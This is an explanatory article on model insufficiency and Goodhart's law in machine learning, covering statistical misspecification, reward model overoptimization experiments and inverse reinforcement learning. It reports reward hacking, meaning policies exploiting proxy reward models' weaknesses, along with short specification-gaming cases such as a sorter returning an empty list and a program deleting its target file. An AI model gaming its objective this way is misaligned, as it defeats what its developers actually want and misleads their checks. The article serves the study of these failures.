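# Model insufficiency in learned systems: what happens when a model cannot represent what it is meant to capture

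## What it means for a learned model to be insufficient

A learned model is insufficient if its form or the way it was fitted makes it too simple to capture a relationship that matters once people or machines act on the model. The term "model insufficiency" comes from AI safety research, where it refers to one way a measure can stop tracking a goal under optimization. The idea is older and comes from statistics, where researchers have asked since at least the 1960s what happens to an estimate when the assumed model is wrong.

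A program that learns from data adjusts a set of numbers, its parameters, to make its outputs match the examples. It can only learn functions that some setting of those parameters produces. If the true relationship is not one of them, more examples of the same kind bring the program closer to the best available approximation, which still differs from the truth. Every model simplifies, and the difference is often harmless. It causes problems when someone relies on the approximation outside the conditions where it was close, and optimization tends to lead outside those conditions.

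### Model classes and a worked example

The model class is the set of all functions or distributions that a learner can express by changing its parameters. Straight lines of the form a + bx make up a small class with two parameters, and a neural network's architecture defines a much larger one. The class is only one influence on which member training produces. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), a paper on the limits of optimizing imperfect objectives, lists the learning objective, initialization, hyperparameters and stopping criterion among the others.

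A problem is realizable if the truth lies inside the model class and misspecified if it lies outside. Both kinds of problem have estimation error, which comes from finite, noisy data and vanishes as more data of the same kind accumulate. With unlimited data, a learner arrives at the member of its class closest to the truth on the distribution that supplies the data. In a realizable problem that member is the truth, but in a misspecified problem it still differs from the truth, and more of the same data cannot remove the remaining error.

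Suppose someone can set a quantity x anywhere between −5 and 5, and the true value of each setting is G(x) = x − 0.05x³. Nobody knows this formula. All observations so far have x spread evenly between −1 and 1, and an analyst fits a straight line to them by least squares, which minimizes the average squared error. With unlimited data, the fitted line is 0.97x. It is accurate to within 0.02 over the observed range, but at x = 5 it gives 4.85, while the true value is −1.25.

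A rising line is highest at its right-hand end, so an optimizer that relies on it sets x to 5. The true value rises only until x is about 2.58, where it peaks at 1.72, and it is negative once x passes 4.47. Moderate optimization using the line therefore improves the true value, but further optimization reverses that improvement.

More observations between −1 and 1 do not help. The table compares the line with a class that has one extra term, a + bx + cx³, and therefore contains the true function. Each observation has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The table splits the error at x = 5 into the typical scatter of the prediction from one sample to the next and the error that remains with unlimited data.

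| Observations | Line: scatter | Line: remaining error | Cubic term added: scatter | Cubic term added: remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.05 | 6.10 | 4.7 | 0 |
| 30,000 | 0.005 | 6.10 | 0.47 | 0 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0005 | 6.10 | 0.05 | 0 |

With 300 observations, the richer class is hardly more useful than the line because its predictions scatter by 4.7, a problem that more data fixes. The line's predictions agree closely from sample to sample, but an analyst who judged it by that agreement would put a narrow margin around 4.85 and miss the true value by six units.

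### Why learning converges to the closest member

"Closest" needs a measure of distance between distributions, and the usual one is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Let g be the true distribution of the data and f the model's. The divergence is

D(g‖f) = ∫ g(x) log [g(x) / f(x)] dx.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how much a model differs from the true distribution. It is the average, over data drawn from the true distribution, of the logarithm of the data's true probability divided by their probability under the model. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are the same. Unlike an ordinary distance, it generally changes if the two distributions are swapped.

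Stanford's *MLE under model misspecification* (2016), a lecture from an introductory statistics course, gives the argument for convergence in a few lines. Maximum likelihood, the standard method of fitting, picks the parameter setting θ for which the average of log f(X|θ) over the observations is largest. As observations accumulate, the law of large numbers carries this average to its expected value under g, which splits into two terms:

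E[log f(X|θ)] = E[log g(X)] − D(g‖f(·|θ)).

Only the divergence depends on θ, so in the limit, maximizing the likelihood minimizes the divergence, whether or not the class contains g. If a single θ minimizes the divergence and some regularity conditions hold, the estimate converges to that θ. For a line with normal noise of fixed variance σ², the divergence is the average squared gap between the line and the truth, divided by 2σ², so least squares and maximum likelihood give the same line, 0.97x.

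The divergence is an average over g, so a region with no data adds nothing to it, however bad the model is there. The error of 6.10 at x = 5 therefore has no effect on the fit.

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, studied Bayesian learners, which hold a probability distribution over parameters and update it on the data. If the model is correct, the updated distribution concentrates on the true value. Berk showed that if the model is wrong, the distribution concentrates on a set that may contain several points, and he gave an example in which it never settles within that set. White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, gave a unified treatment of maximum likelihood under a wrong model and credited Berk and the statistician Peter Huber with independently raising the question. White calls a model correctly specified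 if the true distribution belongs to the assumed family. He found that without this assumption the estimator still converges to a well-defined limit, but the limit may differ from the quantity the analyst wants to know, and the standard significance tests are invalid.

Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) later extended the result to much larger classes in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*. They proved that a Bayesian learner with infinitely many parameters also concentrates near the points of minimal divergence, so flexibility alone does not exempt a class from the rule. Shalizi notes in a review of White's later monograph that some forms of misspecification prevent even convergence to the best approximation.

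### The best fit depends on where the data lie

Suppose the analyst in the cubic example now obtains data from the whole range between −5 and 5. The slope of the best-fitting line drops from 0.97 to 0.25. In general, for x uniform between −L and L, the slope is 1 − 0.03L², which turns negative once L exceeds about 5.8. The slope changes only because the data cover a different range of x, while the cubic function and the model class stay the same.

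Fitting the line to the wider data reduces its error at x = 5 from 6.10 to 2.50 but doesn't improve the decision. The new line, 0.25x, still rises, so its highest point is still at x = 5, where the true value is −1.25. A straight line with a nonzero slope always has its maximum at an end of the range, but the true optimum lies inside the range.

Buja, Berk and colleagues proved in *Models as Approximations, Part I* (2014) that the best-fitting coefficients of a linear regression depend on the distribution of the inputs if and only if the true relationship is nonlinear. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) gives an example in which the truth is x² plus noise. If x is uniform between −1 and 1, the best-fitting line is flat, at a height of one third. If x is uniform between 0 and 1, the line has a slope of 1, and if x is uniform between −1 and 0, it has a slope of −1. Three analysts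 who each sampled one of these ranges would report no effect, a positive effect and a negative effect, even with unlimited data. *Models as Approximations II* (2016) extends the theory beyond linear models and defines a model as misspecified if its fitted parameters depend on the distribution of the inputs.

Buja and colleagues point out that two studies with the same variables and the same model can produce different coefficients without contradicting each other. They also note that a model is more likely to look well specified over a narrow range of inputs, because approximations work better there. In one of their illustrations, the nonlinearity over the narrow range cannot be detected at realistic sample sizes and matters only if the model is used outside that range. They add that with many inputs the range is hard to check, because two datasets can have similar summaries for each input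 but different combinations of inputs. Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model was fitted on and those it is used on. Given enough data, a realizable model can in principle remain accurate under such a shift, whereas a misspecified model's parameters suit only the old distribution.

### Where the term comes from

The phrase "model insufficiency" entered the AI safety literature through Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) repeats the popular version, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The measure is a proxy, a measurable or learned quantity that someone optimizes in place of the real goal.

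Scott Garrabrant's 2017 post *Goodhart Taxonomy* distinguishes four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law and illustrates them with height as a proxy for basketball skill.

- Regressional Goodhart: selecting for a high proxy value also selects for noise, so the tallest candidate is probably not the best player.
- Causal Goodhart: someone raises the proxy by a route that does not affect the goal, or the reverse, like a person who practises basketball in order to grow.
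- Extremal Goodhart: worlds in which the proxy takes an extreme value may differ from the ordinary worlds in which people observed the correlation. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8′11″, owed his height to a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk.
- Adversarial Goodhart: other agents gain a reason to manipulate the proxy, as when aspiring players lie about their height.

Extremal Goodhart is the hardest kind to anticipate because there may be no sign of a breakdown under weak optimization. In the cubic example, anyone who tried settings up to x = 1 would find the line correct to within 0.02. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an introduction to the theory of agents that are part of the world they reason about, compares the difference between extremal and regressional Goodhart to the difference between extrapolation and interpolation.

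The term is not in Garrabrant's list, but it appears in the paper that followed, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), which splits extremal Goodhart into model insufficiency and change in regime. In the paper's simple model of the regressional case, the proxy equals the goal plus random noise. In its model of insufficiency, the added term is instead a function of the system's state, so it changes systematically as selection moves the state. For the line 0.97x, that term is 0.05x³ − 0.03x, which is at most 0.02 in size on the observed range but 6.10 at x = 5.

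Manheim and Garrabrant write that a model can be insufficient because someone had too few observations to uncover the true relationship or because they preferred a simpler measure. Their example from machine learning is underfitting, in which an analyst assumes a low-degree polynomial because the higher-order terms are small in the observed region, and selection then moves towards regions where those terms matter. Garrabrant's earlier post had instead connected extremal Goodhart with overfitting, in which a model fits the noise in its data. Both errors make a model unreliable away from its data. The table above contains a version of each, since the line misses the curvature and the cubic with 300 observations follows the noise.

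Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, gives a sharper definition of extremal model insufficiency, in which the model "omits factors which dominate the system's behavior after optimization". An omitted factor can meet this definition even if its effect in the data is small. In x − 0.05x³, for example, the cubic term cancels only 5 percent of the linear term at x = 1, but at x = 5 it is 6.25 against 5, which makes the result negative.

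### Whether the fault is curable

Manheim and Garrabrant write that the error comes from simplification and inaccuracy and is "not a fundamental issue" of being unable to build an accurate enough estimator. On their account, a better estimator fixes it. Statistical misspecification is stricter, since it means that no model in the class is right. The cubic example fits both descriptions, because adding the missing term and collecting enough data fixes the model completely. But the learner cannot fix it by fitting lines for longer. Someone who at least suspects what is missing has to change the class.

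Manheim has written on both sides of the question. In a follow-up post, *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, he treats extremal effects as mistakes that developers should be able to avoid, for instance by checking results externally before optimizing far into unfamiliar territory. He calls this a well-defined problem, though not an easy one. In the paper on multiparty dynamics, he argues that such failures are inevitable because nobody can fully represent even a moderately complex system. He cites a cybernetics theorem by Conant and Ashby, which he takes to imply that control is always imperfect if the system is more complex than the model.

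The two positions are compatible, because any particular missing term may be repairable even though some term is always missing. But the argument from complexity shows only that some error remains, while Manheim's own definition requires that the error come to dominate after optimization. Whether it does has to be established case by case, from the size of the omitted factor and how far optimization goes.

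### Faults that resemble insufficiency

In a change of regime, the relationship itself differs between regions. Manheim and Garrabrant mention a wind gauge that reads too low above its design speed, and the relation between wind speed and height, which changes above the atmospheric boundary layer. A model can be exactly right throughout the observed region and fail past the boundary. With insufficiency, the same law holds inside and outside the observed range, so the data contain some evidence of what the model lacks. The curvature of x − 0.05x³ is faint between −1 and 1, but a richer class of models recovers it with enough observations. If G were exactly 0.97x up to x = 2 and fell steeply from there, observations between −1 and 1 would contain no evidence of the fall, so no class of models could recover it from them.

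Underspecification differs from insufficiency in that many adequate models are available rather than none. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. These predictors may behave very differently in use, and arbitrary choices such as the random seed determine which one training returns. For example, the class of cubics includes both 0.97x and x − 0.05x³. On the observed range, their average squared errors differ by about 0.00006, while the noise variance is 0.01. A held-out test set of ordinary size would not distinguish them, yet at x = 5 they predict 4.85 and −1.25.

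The practical way to distinguish insufficiency from underspecification is to train several times. D'Amour and colleagues ran otherwise identical training procedures from different seeds in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and health-record prediction, then applied stress tests, which are evaluations on inputs that probe a specific behaviour. The results varied between the trained models, which they take as the mark of underspecification. An insufficient model fails the same way each time, as the line does with its scatter of 0.05. But repeated failure can also come from what D'Amour and colleagues call structural faults, where relying on the wrong feature improves performance on the training data. For example, a skin-lesion classifier relied on the surgical ink that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Every well-trained copy would do the same, and a larger class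 would not help, because the ink is informative in the training data.

A goal that its designer stated wrongly is a separate problem, because it can arise without anything being learned from data. Manheim cites Victoria Krakovna's list of such cases, which includes a program that returned an empty list because an empty list counts as sorted, and another that deleted the file containing the target output. In the terms of the example, the designer wants G but writes down "maximize x". Research on reinforcement learning (training by reward) often calls any such reward "misspecified". *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, for example, uses the word for a reward that correlates with the true objective over some range of behaviours but is not robustly aligned with it. This can be confusing, because in statistics the word describes a model class that does not contain the truth, and a reward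 written by hand has no model class.

### The model as target and as world model

Manheim locates these failures in "the representation of the system and of the goal" that an optimizer uses. A learned model can represent either one. When it represents the goal, it scores outcomes, and the optimizer searches for the highest-scoring one. The main example in current AI is the reward model, a learned function that scores a system's outputs or actions and serves as the target for training or selection. A model that represents the system is called a world model. It predicts the consequences of actions, and the agent judges those consequences by a goal that may be entirely correct.

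Optimizing against a reward model changes the inputs it receives. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* describes this as in effect a distribution shift, so a reward model can be accurate on its training data and still fail to produce the desired behaviour. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studies experimentally what happens as optimization against a reward model increases. It interprets failures outside the training distribution as extremal Goodhart. It also offers a second interpretation, that the proxy does not depend on relevant features, which is close to Manheim's definition of insufficiency.

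The same line causes different problems as a target and as a world model. An optimizer that uses 0.97x as its target chooses x = 5 and records a score of 4.85. That score comes from the faulty model itself, so only a separate measurement of the true value would expose the loss. An agent that uses the line as a world model tries to bring the true value to a chosen level. To reach 1.5, it sets x to 1.55 and obtains 1.36, which is a tolerable miss. If it aims for 4, which the true value never reaches for x between −5 and 5, it sets x to 4.12 and obtains 0.62.

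This agent observes the shortfall and can learn from it. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, study such a loop. In each period, an agent whose model class may be misspecified acts, observes the consequence and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. The feedback does not guarantee a correction. Each action determines which data arrive next, and the best-fitting member of the class changes with the data. The agent's behaviour may never settle, or it may settle into a Berk-Nash equilibrium, a stable state in which the agent acts optimally according to the member of its class that best fits the data its own actions produce.

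## The view that too much optimization is the cause

One view is that too much optimization causes these failures. Every proxy is inexact, and on this view the harm begins when someone searches for the options with the highest scores. Manheim and Garrabrant write that the importance of Goodhart effects depends on how much power is used to optimize the proxy, and they consider AI especially exposed for that reason. *Embedded Agency* likewise describes optimization as amplifying slight differences between the stated goal and the real one.

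A theorem supports this view. In 2022, Joar Skalse and colleagues asked when a proxy is "unhackable", meaning that no improvement on the proxy can lower the true reward. According to the summary in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), apart from trivial cases, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward does. A policy is the rule by which an agent picks its actions or a language model its answers. Hardly any practical proxy meets the ranking condition. On this view, if some error is unavoidable, whether a proxy is useful or dangerous depends on how hard someone optimizes it.

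### Selecting on a noisy score

The simplest faulty proxy is the goal plus random noise, the case that Garrabrant named regressional Goodhart. Let the true value X of each option and the noise Z in its score be independent standard normal variables, and let the score be M = X + Z. For an option with score m, the probability density of X is proportional to

exp(−x²/2) · exp(−(m − x)²/2) = exp(−m²/4) · exp(−(x − m/2)²).

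As a function of x, this is a normal curve centred on m/2 with variance 1/2, so the expected goal at score m is m/2. On average, half of any high score is noise, because the goal and the noise have equal variance. With other variances, the goal's share is Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

The table applies this to someone who scores random options and takes the one with the highest score. The last column gives the result for someone who could see the true values.

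| Options | Winner's score | Winner's true value | Best true value available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

The gap between score and true value widens from 1.09 to 2.29 as the search grows, but the true value also rises. Optimizing against this proxy always produces a true value below the score, but more optimization never makes the outcome worse.

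### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts call this disappointment the optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, give an example with three alternatives whose true values are all zero. Each estimate is unbiased and has a normal error with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a decision maker who takes it at face value expects 0.85 and receives nothing. Choosing the highest estimate introduces a bias, because an alternative is more likely to rank first if its error is positive. With 1,000 such alternatives, the expected disappointment would be 3.24.

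The example is extreme because all the alternatives have the same true value. The disappointment is smaller when the true values are further apart, and this still held after Smith and Winkler corrected their simulation figures in 2007.

Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian methods, which they describe as disciplined skepticism. The analyst starts with a prior belief about the values of alternatives in general and moves each estimate towards it, moving less reliable estimates further. In the example with X and Z, this means halving every score. The forecast is then right on average, but the ranking stays the same, and so does the choice. The adjustment changes the choice only if some estimates are more reliable than others. Suppose true values have mean zero and variance one, and the analyst compares an estimate of 3 with error variance 4 to an estimate of 1 with error variance 0.25. The adjusted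 values are 0.6 and 0.8, so the analyst picks the option with the lower original estimate.

The optimizer's curse is good evidence that selection can cause problems even when no model is wrong. But in Smith and Winkler's example, the problem is that the decision maker overestimates the value of the chosen alternative. All the alternatives are equally good, so comparing fewer of them would not have led to a better choice.

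### When more optimization does harm

The goal falls only if the noise is distributed differently. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) keep the model in which the measure equals the goal plus independent noise, but vary the noise's distribution. They find that the outcome depends on the distribution's tail, which determines how often very large errors occur.

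A comparison between a good option with a true value of 1 and a bad option with a true value of 0 shows why. The good option scores m if its error is m − 1, and the bad one scores m if its error is m. The table gives the ratio of the probability densities of these two errors, which measures how strongly the score favours the good option.

| Distribution of the error | Score 2 | Score 10 | Score 100 |
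|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 4.5 | 13,360 | above 10⁴³ |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Power law, density falling as x^−3.5 | 11.3 | 1.4 | 1.04 |

With normally distributed errors, the higher the score, the stronger the evidence of quality. With exponential errors, the evidence stops getting stronger as scores rise, and with power-law errors it eventually disappears. This is because a very large score in the power-law case almost certainly comes from a very large error, and such an error is about as likely for a bad option as for a good one.

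El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove the corresponding results for a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the measure's errors are exponentially distributed, the expected goal rises to a plateau and stays there as selection becomes stricter. They call this a weak Goodhart's law, since further optimization is useless but harmless. If the errors follow a power law, the expected goal rises and then drops sharply to the average of a random pick. They call this the strong form, in which the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scorers. If the goal also has a power-law distribution, the measure is an excellent guide at the top when the goal has the thicker tail, but optimization is counterproductive when the errors have a much thicker tail.

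They also give a rough rule for how selective one can safely be. If the correlation between measure and goal is 0.9, picking anything narrower than the top 49 percent may backfire, and safely picking the top 1 percent would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule fits the bounded goal and should not be generalized, because in their example with power laws on both sides, the harm begins only when about one in four million is selected.

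These results all assume that the discrepancy is independent of the goal. In their last theorem, El-Mhamdi and Hoang drop that assumption and construct a case in which optimization drives the expected goal towards minus infinity. The discrepancy has mean zero and the same small variance at every value of the goal, so an analyst who checked only its mean and variance would find nothing wrong. But its tail is thicker where the goal's value is lower, so strict selection picks the worst options.

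*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) studies dependence between the goal and the discrepancy more systematically. It adds a "benign" class, in which the correlation among top scorers goes to zero while the goal keeps rising to its maximum. It reserves "strong" for cases in which the goal falls to its minimum. If the goal and the discrepancy are jointly normal and the goal varies more, the outcome is benign whatever the correlation between them. In the paper's heavy-tailed example, large discrepancies go together with low values of the goal, and optimization drives the goal to its minimum. The fall is faster if the discrepancy's tail is lighter, the reverse of what the independent case would suggest. The severity of the outcome therefore depends on how the discrepancy is related to the goal as well as on its tail.

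That dependence is typical of a model that omits a factor. The omission causes an error that depends on the option chosen, as with the missing cubic term earlier, so there is no reason to expect the error to be independent of the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's simulation of a recommender system has the same kind of error. A user's stated taste drifts towards whatever the system has already shown, and the measure used to choose the system underestimates this drift by a factor of ten in one coefficient. Across 100,000 candidate systems, the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.8. The system with the highest measured score, 61,099, has a true value of 986, while the highest true value among the candidates is 56,539.

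Even with independent heavy-tailed noise, the harm falls on people who take the score at face value. Someone who knew the distributions could calculate the expected value of the goal at each score and choose the option where it is highest. They would pass over absurdly high scores, and a wider search would not lower their expected result. Selection pressure alone therefore explains disappointment and diminishing returns, but a decline also requires the score to be a wrong estimate of the goal. That error is a fault in a model, even if only in the model of the noise.

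### The gold reward model experiments

The first careful measurements came from reward models for language models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, which Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI published in 2022, avoids the expense of human judgments by using a large reward model instead. This "gold" model, with 6 billion parameters, labeled the better of two answers in 100,000 pairs. The researchers trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90 percent of these labels. Because the gold model can score any answer, they could track the "true" reward while they optimized against a proxy. The models belonged to the GPT-3 generation, and the policy in most experiments had 1.2 billion parameters.

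Gao and colleagues optimized in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the policy itself so that its answers score higher. They measured the amount of optimization by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the optimized policy and the initial one. For best-of-n this is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.4 for n = 10 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. With d as the square root of the divergence, two curves fitted the gold reward R:

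best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d).

The coefficient α sets the initial gain, and β sets how fast it erodes. For best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at α²/4β when d = α/2β, and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), and the gain falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they tested it at n = 60,000.

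Larger proxy reward models did better. In best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. In reinforcement learning, a single α fit all proxy sizes, and only β fell as the proxy grew. If α stays fixed, halving β doubles both the height of the best-of-n peak and the distance to it. More training data also helped, though less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size performed close to chance.

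The size of the policy mattered surprisingly little. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than the smaller one because it started from a better position, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence. Reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-n for the same effect, so Gao and colleagues caution against using divergence to compare methods. This complicates the view that too much optimization is the cause, because divergence is the usual measure of how much optimization has taken place.

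They attribute the fall in gold reward to more than the amount of optimization. They prove a version of the m/2 result and note that if noise of this kind were the only problem, the gold reward would always rise with the proxy reward. It fell, so there must be another cause. They attribute part of the shortfall in α to regressional Goodhart, but they expect the decline, and most of β, to come from the proxy's failure outside its training distribution. As an example, they imagine training data in which longer answers are always better. The proxy then learns to reward length without limit, even when more length no longer improves the answer.

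On this reading, the decline is partly due to insufficiency. The proxies had the same architecture as the gold model but at most half its parameters, so they probably could not represent some of what it computed, and β shrank as the proxies grew. But a proxy of fixed size also did better with more training data, which suggests that estimation error contributed too. The experiment cannot separate the two contributions. It also leaves out any difference between the gold model and what people want, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge.

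### What later measurements changed

Rafael Rafailov and colleagues found the same rise and fall in 2024 in methods that train a policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. The dependence on data stayed unclear until Aouad and colleagues repeated the gold-model design with a judge of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They derive a limit on the gain from M comparisons and a divergence budget K:

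gain ≤ σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward between answers and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The logarithm arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the best of N normal draws exceeds the average by only about σ√(2 log N). Once K passes the logarithm of the relevant data, further optimization has nothing left to find.

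The experiments raised the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the peak gold reward of each proxy. The peak closely followed the square root of log M, with an R² of 0.992 for the smallest proxy. For that proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, at 0.990, while growth in proportion to M reached only 0.571. Under either logarithmic form, the peak grows much more slowly than the amount of data. The square root of log M increases by only 40 percent over this 500-fold increase in comparisons.

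The bound applies to every method of fitting a proxy, which makes it the best argument yet that the limit lies in the search and the data. However, it only limits gains and does not imply a decline. The proxy in the proof is the expected reward given the comparisons, and a policy optimized against it earns, on average, exactly the reward the proxy predicts. Real proxies only approximate that expected reward, so optimizing a policy against them can lower its gold reward.

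Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, tested reward models that write their verdict on two stories as text. These judges had 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and a fixed judge with 32 billion served as the gold standard. Three results bear on the selection view.

Policy size mattered more than in 2022. When a judge with 4 billion parameters reasoned before its verdict, the two smallest policies reached their best gold rating near the end of training, after about 460 steps. A policy with 4 billion parameters peaked around step 320, and one with 8 billion around step 130. This is consistent with stronger optimizers finding a judge's weaknesses sooner, though Raychev and colleagues say their data do not establish the mechanism.

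Weaker optimization did not help in these runs. Training penalized departures from the initial policy, and the gold rating was highest at the smallest penalty tested. The runs may have ended before the point where more optimization starts to lower the gold rating, but within the range tested, the policies were, if anything, optimized too little.

Finally, a judge's accuracy on fixed test pairs did not predict how well it worked as a training target. A judge that agreed with the gold judge on 79.2 percent of the pairs trained a better policy than a later version that agreed on 82.3 percent. Gao and colleagues had reported weak evidence that proxies with equal test loss are equally robust to optimization, and this result counts against that claim. All of these ratings depend on the gold judge, however, and when Raychev and colleagues had a different model compare stories from two kinds of trained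 policy, it agreed with the gold judge in only 42 of 80 cases.

### Overoptimization and insufficiency compared

Overoptimization means optimizing a proxy past the point where the goal stops improving, whereas a model can be insufficient before any optimization begins. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) classify insufficiency under overoptimization, because they introduce all the categories in their taxonomy as failure modes of it. Newer work often treats the two as joint causes. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, argue that a reward model compresses a complex goal into a simple score, partly because its capacity is limited, and that optimization then pushes the policy to exploit what the score leaves out. This describes many real failures, but insufficiency and overoptimization can each occur without the other.

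In 2023, Banghua Zhu, Michael Jordan and Jiantao Jiao published a result that shows overoptimization without insufficiency. They studied preference data that follow the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers A to B depends only on the difference between their scores. The true scores are a linear function of known features, and the learner fits a function of the same kind, so the problem is realizable and the estimate converges to the truth. Yet a policy that maximizes the estimated reward can fail, as Aouad and colleagues report, whereas one that maximizes a deliberately pessimistic estimate succeeds if the data cover the relevant options well enough. With finite data, some options have unreliable scores, and maximization favours those whose scores are overestimated.

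A model can be insufficient without overoptimization. Suppose a firm takes the imagined reward model that learned to equate length with quality and uses it only to monitor reports by its staff. Nobody sees the scores or selects on them. If a new kind of case calls for much longer reports, the model overrates them all because its inputs have changed, even though nobody has optimized anything.

The two faults also respond differently to treatment.

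| Intervention | Overoptimization of a sufficient model | Insufficient model |
|---|---|---|
| More data of the same kind | Shrinks the estimation error, so the goal can rise further before it turns | Steadies the predictions but leaves the error of the best-fitting member |
| A richer model class | Does not help, and may add estimation error | Removes the error if the class now contains the truth and the data suffice to find it |
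| Weaker optimization | Avoids the loss and gives up some possible gain | Leaves the model as wrong as before but keeps the optimizer where the error is small |
| Data from where the optimizer goes | Shrinks the estimation error among the options that selection favours | Improves the fit there, possibly at the expense of other regions, while the class stays wrong |

Gao and colleagues worked out what the last intervention would do in their setting, though they did not run the experiment. Suppose that a developer divides the optimization into k rounds and trains a new reward model on fresh labels before each one. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up, each round covers d/k and contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)). The total is

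R = d(α − β log d + β log k),

which exceeds the result of a single round by βd log k. Fresh data would thus offset some of the erosion that they ascribe to failures outside the training distribution, and it would leave the regressional part in α untouched.

Weaker optimization can prevent a loss in both columns of the table, so a developer who avoids a decline by stopping early still does not know which fault the model had. To find out, the developer has to hold the optimization fixed and vary the data and the model class separately. Gao and colleagues came close to this in their 2022 experiments with best-of-n sampling, where they tried all combinations of reward-model size and data size. Increasing either one raised the gold reward, as one would expect if both faults were present.

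## The view that the model has the wrong form: inferring goals from behaviour

Other researchers place the fault earlier, in the choice of the model's form, and argue that optimization only exposes this error. This is clearest in inverse reinforcement learning, which is used to infer what a person wants from what they do. The method searches for a reward function, which scores each step, that would explain the person's behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a given reward function and searches for a policy that suits it.

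Some engineers use the method only to imitate an expert, and a wrong reward function does no harm if the imitation is good. Others want to learn what people value, so they need the reward function itself to be right. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, for example, has proposed the method as a way for AI systems to learn human values.

Behaviour alone does not determine a reward function. A shopper who walks past a cake may dislike cake, be on a diet or not have seen it. The learner therefore needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how people's rewards lead to their actions. If that assumption is wrong, the true combination of reward and behavioural model lies outside the model class.

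### Three assumed links between rewards and actions

Let Q(s, a) be the total future reward a person can expect after taking action a in situation s and acting as well as possible from then on. A reward that arrives t steps later is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. Most work uses one of three behavioural models.

- Optimality: the person always takes an action with the highest Q.
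- Boltzmann rationality: the person takes better actions more often, with a probability proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)). The number β is the degree of rationality. At zero the person acts at random, and as β grows the behaviour approaches optimality.
- Maximal causal entropy: the person maximizes the expected discounted sum of R + αH, where R is the reward at each step, H is the entropy of the person's choice (a measure of its randomness) and α is a weight.

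For a single choice, the last two models coincide if β = 1/α, and with two options and β = 1 they reduce to the Bradley-Terry model. They differ over sequences of choices. A Boltzmann-rational person values an action as if every later choice would be perfect. Under causal entropy, having more options is itself valuable, so a situation with n equally good options worth q each is worth q + α log n. With α = 1, a street with ten restaurants worth 5 each is worth 7.3, so a person who fits this model would prefer it to a street with one restaurant worth 7.

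### Errors about knowledge, ability and plans

*Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Steinhardt and Evans, 2017) describes ways these models lead to wrong conclusions about what people want. Several involve wrong assumptions about what a person knows or remembers. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a learner that assumes full knowledge infers that the person wanted a walk. If someone keeps forgetting a password, it infers that they intend to keep resetting it. The learner can also be wrong about what a person is able to do. If it wrongly assumes that an action was possible, it may infer that the person places a high value on avoiding that action.

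They also ran a small simulation. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. The work lowers her utility by 1, finishing brings an unknown reward, and she waits until the last day. One learner treats her as optimal apart from random noise. After six days of waiting, it assigns a very high probability to the reward being below 1, which would mean that Alice does not care about the task. When she finally does the work, its estimate returns to roughly where it began, because it now attributes the whole sequence to noise. Another learner allows for hyperbolic discounting, in which people give extra weight to immediate outcomes and so keep postponing unpleasant tasks they had planned to do. This learner never assigns a high probability to Alice not caring.

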